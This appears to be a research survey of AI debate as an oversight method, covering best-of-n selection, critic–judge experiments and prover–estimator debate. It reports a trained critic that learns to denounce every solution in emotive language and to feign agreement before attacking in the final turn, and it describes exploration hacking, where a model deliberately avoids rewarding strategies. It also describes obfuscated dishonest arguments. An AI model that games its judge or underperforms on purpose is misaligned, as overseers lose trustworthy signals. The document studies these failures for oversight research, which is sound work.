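Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and its results depend on many settings. A simpler way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs and applies more pressure as n increases.

The usual measure of the dose is the KL divergence from the original model. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 outputs must all score lower. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected outputs. The average of log u is −1/n for these outputs, so the distance is

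log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so sixteen times as many samples move the model about five times as far.

If a proposer is right 30% of the time, a perfect judge choosing the best of four answers would raise that to 76%. Choosing the best of 64 would almost always give a right answer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs, equally likely, the best of 64 samples is almost certainly the better output, but the true distance is only log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with long answers.

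*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a curve for this method too. With d as the square root of the distance, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a KL divergence of 3.17 doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both. The methods look more alike when the true score is plotted against the judge's score. Best-of-n may therefore show which way a judge's reward pushes a model, but it is less informative about how far training would move it.

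### Selecting proposals and critiques

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n in 2026 to put pressure on each player in a debate separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took more than 52,000 calls and about $500 per question. The main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which could answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution was correct. Its score for the proposer was

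P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

With all these scores in hand, the researchers could calculate the effect of any n without generating anything new. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, best-of-n selects it with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The researchers varied n from 1 to 20 for the proposer. The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. For the critic, they reversed the ranking to favour critiques that lowered the judge's score. They then chose among solutions by their average score against the selected critiques.

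The 28 questions came from programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles that require finding the rule behind coloured grids) and theorem proving in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Most of Sonnet's attempts at the questions failed, which left room for improvement.

With the judge alone, more selection raised the proposer's win rate (its average score from the judge) but made the programming answers worse. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it raised the win rate and reduced accuracy.

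Arcadia Alignment focused on the accuracy of the selected proposals rather than that of the judge. A judge can make many mistakes and still improve a proposer, provided it tends to score correct solutions above wrong ones. On programming without a critic, the judge evidently did not rank correct solutions above wrong ones among the highest-scoring answers.

Debate also gives the judge more text, and writing more might by itself help the proposer. The researchers therefore let the proposer write extra reasoning, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better than extra reasoning on programming and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on Lean. Letting the judge reason before answering the programming questions changed little, except that proposals improved somewhat when there was no critic.

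Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A critique written on instruction, without any selection, gave nearly all the benefit. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests that extra critiques help mainly when the judge's scores are averaged over them, which makes each solution's score less noisy.

Selection did help on some programming questions where the critic could sometimes find an input that broke the program. In one example, the program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critic wrote two critiques that tested the program on a star with a centre and two tips, where the program's answer was 6. In the first, the critic also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. In the second, the critic calculated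 4 and said the program was broken, and the judge gave it a score of zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success. That critique won by convincing the judge that the program was wrong, which it was, but the critique's own calculation was also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and then four on average to reach the other. A judge that accepts a wrong calculation could just as easily reject a correct program.

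The null result for selecting critiques is weak evidence that a stronger critic is unnecessary. Heavy selection relies on only a few samples from the pool, so noise hides small effects, and accuracy was already close to its ceiling in some of the debates. The proposer may also need more than 20 samples, a distance of about 2.05, before it starts to exploit an ordinary critic.

A more basic limitation of best-of-n is that it handles each question separately, so it can't show a trick spreading from one question to the next, as flattering remarks did in DeepMind's training runs. It also can't select a trick that appears in none of the 50 solutions, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare behaviour more common in stages.

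### Training both players

In another 2026 project, researchers trained debaters with reinforcement learning. Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The proposer chose its own answer to a competition-style maths problem, and the critic then attacked that answer. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic responded last. The judge's verdict determined the rewards, which were zero-sum.

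For comparison, the researchers also trained some proposers to argue before the judge unopposed and rewarded others for correct answers. Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. Both forms of debate produced higher accuracy than unopposed argument and lower accuracy than rewarding correct answers, the same order as in DeepMind's experiment. When Qwen3-30B-A3B replaced Llama as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

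Llama's verdicts, meanwhile, got worse. After about 50 training steps in the longer debates, Llama began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to first say that a solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the change was slower and less extreme.

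The proposals could keep improving because training compared each attempt with others at the same problem. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so a correct solution earns 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. Suppose the critic's abuse later reduces these rates to 20% and 5%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 81% to about 43%, and the proposer loses most debates. But a correct solution still earns 0.15 more on average, so the proposer still has an incentive to be correct.

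This protection weakens as the difference shrinks, because noise in the verdicts then matters more. The difference disappears if the critic wins every debate, as it nearly did in DeepMind's early runs.

The researchers ran each method only once, and they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the unopposed proposer. The results are encouraging about debate as a whole, but they can't show that training the critic was useful, because the researchers never trained the proposer against a fixed critic.

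### When a critic helps without any training

A critic can help only if it gives the judge something the judge couldn't work out alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested this without training or selection. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as critic and decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged the solution. This judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

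They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines precision, the share of answers the judge puts in the category that belong there, with recall, the share of answers belonging there that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts everything, accuracy is 60% but macro-F1 is only 0.375, because the judge never identifies a wrong answer and so its F1 score for "incorrect" is 0.

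| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Proposer defends it unopposed | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
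| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat an unopposed defence in five of the eight cases. In one of those five, maths with the gpt-oss judge, the judge did as well when it read only the answer as it did with a full debate. Debate beat the unopposed defence there only because the proposer's defence had misled the judge.

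*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers the code and logic results and proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. It isn't enough for debaters to be better at checking than at solving, because all of them were, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. In those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone, so it had no better judgment to pass on.

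The researchers also examined the explanations behind correct verdicts. In full debates, judges from the three pairs that benefited did their own checking 91% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time when the proposer argued alone, but only 31% of the time when a critic joined, mostly summarising what the critic had said instead. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't establish how much each one matters.

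Even a judge that shows its work may be relying on the critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases in a category that it identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop probably comes from question difficulty, since critics tend to fail on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from the critic's better judgment, which the judge may largely accept without checking.

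A judge's trust in criticism is acceptable if the critic is honest and usually right. It becomes dangerous when the critic is trained to win, because the critic can easily earn reward by exploiting that trust, as the angry critic did in the reinforcement-learning experiment.

Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the pairs that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. On code, replacing the Qwen judge with a copy of the debater raised the judge's score with an unopposed proposer from 0.692 to 0.805 but hardly changed its score with debate, so the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Even with the original judge, a simpler prompt reduced the benefit to 7.3 points.

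One commenter objected that a critic free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent, and that macro-F1 might favour debate. The researchers agreed that their game wasn't adversarial, but showed that debate also improved ordinary accuracy. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, accuracy rose by 7.6 points, about half the gain in macro-F1.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments apply different amounts of pressure and give the critic different degrees of freedom.

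| Experiment | How players improve | The critic's position | Effect on proposals | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for both | Rewarded for defeating the solution | More accurate than with the judge alone | Exploited more slowly than without a critic |
| Reinforcement learning with Qwen and Llama | Reinforcement learning for both | Rewarded for defeating the solution | More accurate than with the weak judge alone | Rejected more correct solutions |
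| Arcadia Alignment | Selection from a fixed pool | Told never to concede | Usually more accurate | Not the main measure |
| Elasky and colleagues | No improvement | Free to agree | Unchanged | More accurate if the critic is better and the judge checks |

Debate seems to help most when the judge is too weak to assess the answer alone but strong enough to follow a criticism. The strong Qwen judge in the reinforcement-learning project had little need for a critic. At the other extreme, Llama was swayed by a critic that offered nothing useful. Whether debate helps a judge can also change during training, as the debaters learn the judge's weaknesses.

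The task determines how easily the judge can settle a dispute. If a critic gives an input on which a program fails, the judge can check the claim with one calculation. A mistake in a Lean proof may depend on what a particular command does, which a weak judge may not know. This could explain why rebuttals helped the judge on programming but misled it on Lean, though there were few questions.

Rebuttals helped in Arcadia Alignment's work but not in Elasky and colleagues', perhaps because Elasky's critics could choose a side. Arcadia's critics had to attack every solution and couldn't reason privately first, so they often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one. A rebuttal let the proposer answer the false ones. A critic that thinks first and agrees with good solutions makes fewer false accusations, so there is less to rebut. Similarly, in DeepMind's experiment, a reply helped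 only when the judge was weaker and the critic had begun to bluff.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia found an ordinary critic sufficient, but DeepMind's untrained critics were no better than having none. The results may differ because a long training run gives the proposer many more chances to exploit a fixed critic than a choice among 20 solutions does. Training critics in an adversarial game also doesn't guarantee that they will be good. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that players in a related game settled into uninformative strategies despite the game's theoretical incentives.

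Much of this evidence is preliminary. The best-of-n debate study and the reinforcement-learning update are forum posts without formal peer review, and the paper by Elasky and colleagues is a preprint. Beirami and colleagues published a peer-reviewed analysis of best-of-n at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, but it doesn't concern debate. A more decisive experiment would use the same judge to train identical proposers, one against a fixed critic and one against a learning critic, until the first had learned to exploit the fixed critic.

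## Prover–estimator debate, the theorem and the trained players

To expose a bad solution honestly, a critic has to find a mistake in it. But some false arguments contain a mistake that neither debater can find, although both know it must be there. In 2025, researchers designed a form of debate meant to stop such arguments from winning, and proved that its best players would nearly always give correct answers. The proof does not show whether training can produce those players, and the first published attempt did not produce them.

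### Mistakes that nobody can find

In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could expose Alice's false total because he could count the primes in each half of the range. Suppose instead that the question is whether a particular 600-digit number is prime, and that the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

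Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably choose one without a factor, and Alice wins. If she keeps splitting each range into ten, random challenges in a three-round debate will reach the false claim only once in a thousand attempts.

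This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after running debates between people. They thought a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been using, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and then repeats this with another claim. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such claims are false, which is enough to support the argument, and even the debater may not know which ones they are.

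Honest arguments can look just like this to a judge. A long honest argument may also fail if any one step is wrong, so a dishonest opponent can say it probably contains a mistake without naming one. In the physics debates, one honest argument had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At its end points, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points (about 100% against 96%), so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

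Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example to cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried about cases without such an obvious warning sign. They also expected the problem to limit iterated amplification, since H relies on the same kind of splitting.

### How the new game works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the mistake. Alice, now called the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The game goes as follows:

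1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability p that the main claim is true. Alice earns a small initial reward, on average in proportion to the probability that Bob gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part, which can depend on whether the parts before it are true.
4. Software draws true or false for each part according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then hold. This checks whether his new probabilities agree with p.
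5. Alice chooses one part, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judges the claim that remains, and the software compares the verdict with Bob's probability for it.

Alice's reward in each round is

ρ^(−k) · s · (M − p),

where k is the number of rounds still to come. M is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't, according to the random draw or, in the last round, the judge. If Alice called p too low, s is +1; if she called it too high, s is −1; and if she called it about right, s is 0. Alice therefore gains only if Bob is wrong in the direction she named. Bob loses whatever she gains. The number ρ makes later rounds count for more, and its size depends on the kind of argument Alice is making.

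### One round in numbers

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a hotel is near the beach. Her evidence is a map, a guest's photograph and a taxi receipt, and the claim holds if at least two are genuine. For an argument of this form, ρ is 1.5. Alice splits the claim once, then the judge checks one piece of evidence. The initial reward is multiplied by 1/ρ² (0.44), the consistency check by 1/ρ (0.67), and the judge's check by 1.

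| What Bob does | Initial reward | Consistency check | Judge's check | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim and all the evidence 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then each piece of evidence 100% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then each piece of evidence 29% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth. If he says 20% and then accepts all the evidence, he contradicts himself by 80 points and loses 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.53. He can avoid the contradiction by giving each piece of evidence a 29% chance of being genuine, because the chance that at least two are genuine is then 20%. But the judge will find that whichever piece Alice chose is genuine, so Bob's estimate for it was 71 points too low.

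Consider again the false claim that the 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs the quick test and gives the claim 0%, so Alice gets no initial reward. He gives 90% to each of the ten statements that a range contains no factor, and assumes that exactly one is false. That agrees with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. If she then picks a range and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would need to know something about where the factor is.

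*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer can say where. Bob, the estimator, can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and Alice, the prover, can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

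### What the theorem guarantees

ρ measures how stable an argument is. A way of splitting a claim into parts is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the parts' probabilities change the claim's probability by at most ρe. Errors of 10 points in each part can change the claim's probability by at most 15 points if the claim needs two out of three pieces of evidence, but by up to 100 points if it needs all ten of its parts to be true.

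Such fragile arguments are a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose the number is prime, but Bob gives that claim 0% and each of the ten ranges 90%. His estimates are consistent, and although he is 100 points off on the main claim, he is only 10 points off on whichever range Alice chooses. To keep Bob from gaining by this lie, however deep the debate goes, each round has to count ten times as much as the one before.

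That makes the reward for a correct answer small. With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can be sure of an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, this is about 0.2 if ρ is 1.5 and 0.0001 if ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, or about three debates if ρ is 1.5 and a thousand if ρ is 10.

The theorem assumes that:

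- some strategy available to Alice answers the main question and every subquestion correctly;
- her way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable;
- the human's judgments in the last round are correct;
- Bob can use somewhat more computation than Alice.

The assumptions about Alice's answers and about stability may each fail on a small share ε of questions. Under these conditions, an honest Alice can secure the reward above. If Alice is right on only a share c of questions, Bob can limit her to roughly c times that reward. Alice therefore does best by being right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that in any approximate equilibrium, her answers are wrong on fewer than 5ε of questions, or fewer than 5% if ε is 1%.

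The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice couldn't have done better by committing to a different one. "Approximate" means that neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, and here that amount has to be less than ε/ρ^(d+1). More fragile arguments have a larger ρ, so they require the players to be closer to perfect. With three rounds and an ε of 1%, the bound is about 0.002 if ρ is 1.5 and one millionth if ρ is 10.

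Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low even if her argument is unstable and full of subquestions nobody can answer. So without stability the game is less useful, because an honest Alice may fail to win, but it still gives Alice no reason to lie.

### Barnes's reservation and the authors' limits

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes had raised the difficulty of doing this without also rejecting long honest arguments in 2020, and she didn't think the new game solved her original examples.

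Barnes's objection was partly about stability. In the first version of the paper, an error in the whole had to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. Barnes pointed out that this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. A later revision corrected the definition so that ρ can be large enough to allow such proofs. But her objection still applies to the number of attempts a debate needs. If all ten parts have to be true, a three-round debate again needs about a thousand attempts, as many as when Bob chose ranges at random.

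Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, one of his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why the result shouldn't count as a significant advance for people who had feared that obfuscation would fool the judge. The result does help with that fear, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check. On those questions, the judge may avoid being fooled and still not learn the answer.

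Alice can make an argument more stable by offering several independent pieces of evidence for each claim, so that a few can be wrong without changing the conclusion. Researchers who combine many studies test for similar stability by leaving out each study in turn to see whether the result changes. But the game includes no check that the evidence is independent. If the map, the photograph and the receipt all came from the hotel's own website, one dishonest manager could have faked all three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when debaters rely on this method, safety also depends on independence.

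The guarantee also holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. It assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows, for example because both are copies of one model. Irving wrote in the comments that if Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. A reader described a judge who always finds cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice could choose parts on which the judge's answers contradict one another, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this kind of systematic bias can break the scheme.

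Buhl and colleagues add that Alice might use a word in different senses. "Near the beach" could mean five minutes on foot in one part of her argument and five minutes by car in another, and each part would pass when judged alone. Prover–estimator debate doesn't penalise such inconsistencies, though some other forms of debate do.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

A theorem about equilibrium play applies to a trained model only if training brings the model close to that play. For comparison, perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, but that doesn't predict the result of a game between two beginners or guarantee that they will become perfect with practice.

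Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a fairly small Bob with the right strategy exists, but their proof doesn't provide a way to train him. They construct his strategy by a form of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, and every step requires the true answers, which nobody could feasibly compute. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts in a claim, so each claim can have only a few.

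The paper suggests using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, because Bob can keep it below a known threshold if she is often wrong. This only works if Bob plays well, since a badly trained Bob would let a dishonest Alice score highly too.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that learning can fail even when a winning strategy exists. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides, and their only feedback is one verdict per question. Lechner and colleagues construct games in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, though cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

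Errors by the judge can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the debaters. In some of the games that Lechner and colleagues construct, the best cooperating debaters make only five mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of 500 if the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. A learner that saw the answers directly, with 100 of them wrong, could keep its mistakes to about 100 plus a smaller term. These worst cases rule out any general argument that a well-designed game must be learnable, but they were built for a simpler kind of debate, so they don't establish that prover–estimator debate is unlearnable.

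The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which was written with prover–estimator debate in mind, makes this an explicit assumption. To defend the claim that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play, a company would have to establish that:

1. players with realistic computing power can reach an approximate equilibrium;
2. training has settled at a point where neither player is still improving;
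3. that point is an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, where neither player could do much better with a completely different strategy.

A mathematical proof could support the claim that such players exist, and rewards levelling off would suggest that training has settled. There is much less evidence that training would produce such players. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can efficiently solve small games of this type, in which every strategy fits in a table, but no table could list everything a language model might say. Training might also take far too long. A model that has learned from many examples, like an experienced doctor who recognises an illness at a glance, might need an enormous argument to justify its conclusion step by step.

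Training can also get stuck at a mediocre strategy that any small change would make worse, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that this won't happen. They guess that exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids rewarding strategies, is the more serious danger, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. One test they propose is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking.

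### The first attempt to train the players

Guan and Hou of Harvard University tried to train language models to play the game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into parts, the estimator estimated the probability that each part was true, and the prover chose one part to continue with. They repeated these steps until they reached a claim simple enough to check.

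Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou used two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of a human judge. These models checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question. The estimator learned after every iteration and the prover only after every fifth, by reinforcement learning. This follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it.

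The main measure of the estimator was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25. With training, the estimator's score stayed in a somewhat narrower range than without it, but it fluctuated and didn't steadily improve. Its accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 60%.

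The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou think a prover that never learned would have done about as well.

They also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's score still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed close to zero. In a debate they reproduce from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's first part didn't properly represent the main claim, and the next part had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

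Guan and Hou report in their abstract that the players settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. The measurements support the claim that the strategies conveyed no useful information. They don't show much exploitation, because a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have moved away from its original behaviour and earned more reward. The players seem to have learned very little, rather than reached a bad equilibrium.

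### Was the failure only about scale?

Guan and Hou argue that the failure was "structural" and not caused by small models or by how they implemented the game. In their plausible account, when the prover splits a claim badly, the final claims are vague, so the judge's verdicts are noisy. Noisy verdicts make it hard for the estimator to learn good probabilities, and the prover then gets little useful reward for splitting claims better. The poor results with larger models also slightly support their argument.

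But in their list of limitations, they name small models and limited computing power as likely contributors. Even the 8-billion-parameter model is small, and it took four days to train for 120 iterations. A more capable prover might split claims sensibly from the start, so that the chain of causes never begins. The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every subquestion correctly. A model that can't produce a relevant subquestion is far from meeting this condition, so its failure isn't evidence against the theorem.

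Invalid answers make the results harder to interpret. When the estimator in the untrained comparison failed to give a valid probability, the software sometimes recorded a Brier score of zero, a perfect score. If a fifth of the answers were invalid and scored zero, and the rest were all 50%, the average would be 0.20 instead of 0.25. Training the estimator to follow the format could then worsen its score even if its judgment hadn't changed.

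Guan and Hou also changed the game in several ways:

- **The estimator's goal.** It learned from the judge's labels for the parts, and not from what it won or lost against the prover, so the players were no longer in a zero-sum game.
- **The prover's reward.** It depended on exposing bad probabilities and on reaching correct final answers. The theorem relies on exact payoffs for inconsistency that grow from round to round.
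- **Stability.** They used repeated checks by the judge to reflect this requirement. Repeated checks can reduce random errors in the verdicts, but they don't make a fragile argument robust.
- **Depth.** To save computation, they kept debates short, which left little room for obfuscated arguments. They planted no hidden mistakes and didn't measure obfuscation.

They planned to compare the game with direct answers and with ordinary debate, but reported no results for either. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the difficulty came from prover–estimator debate or from training these models on this task in general. Kenton and colleagues did improve a model's performance in mathematics by training it on a simpler debate game, with far more capable players. Their result doesn't show whether gradient-based training can find good strategies in prover–estimator debate, which is more complicated.

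### What a fairer test would need

Guan and Hou propose building up the experiment in stages. Researchers would begin with claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in a passage, so that the rewards are reliable. Before any reinforcement learning, they would measure whether the prover's parts support the main claim, and train the estimator on a clean set of parts until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train the prover against this fixed estimator, later let both players learn, and finally run tests with deliberately hidden mistakes.

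The test should also use the theorem's payoffs in at least one version and count an invalid probability as a failure. The players must be able to answer the subquestions when asked directly. Otherwise, the researchers will learn nothing about whether the game encourages players to report what they know.

Good questions would give the debaters knowledge that the judge lacks. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Barnes wanted experiments to test whether well-trained human judges who study each debate closely reach the right answer very reliably. She would not be satisfied with a small improvement over a baseline, even if it were statistically significant.

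Finally, the researchers would have to check how close the players are to equilibrium. They could freeze Alice, train several new Bobs against her from different starting points, and see whether any does better than the original. Finding no improvement wouldn't prove that none is possible, and even measuring the payoffs precisely enough could take many debates. In the example with three rounds and a ρ of 1.5, neither player must be able to gain more than 0.002 by changing strategy. If payoffs typically vary by about 1 from debate to debate, it takes around 250,000 debates to measure an average that precisely. With a ρ of 10, it would take about a trillion.
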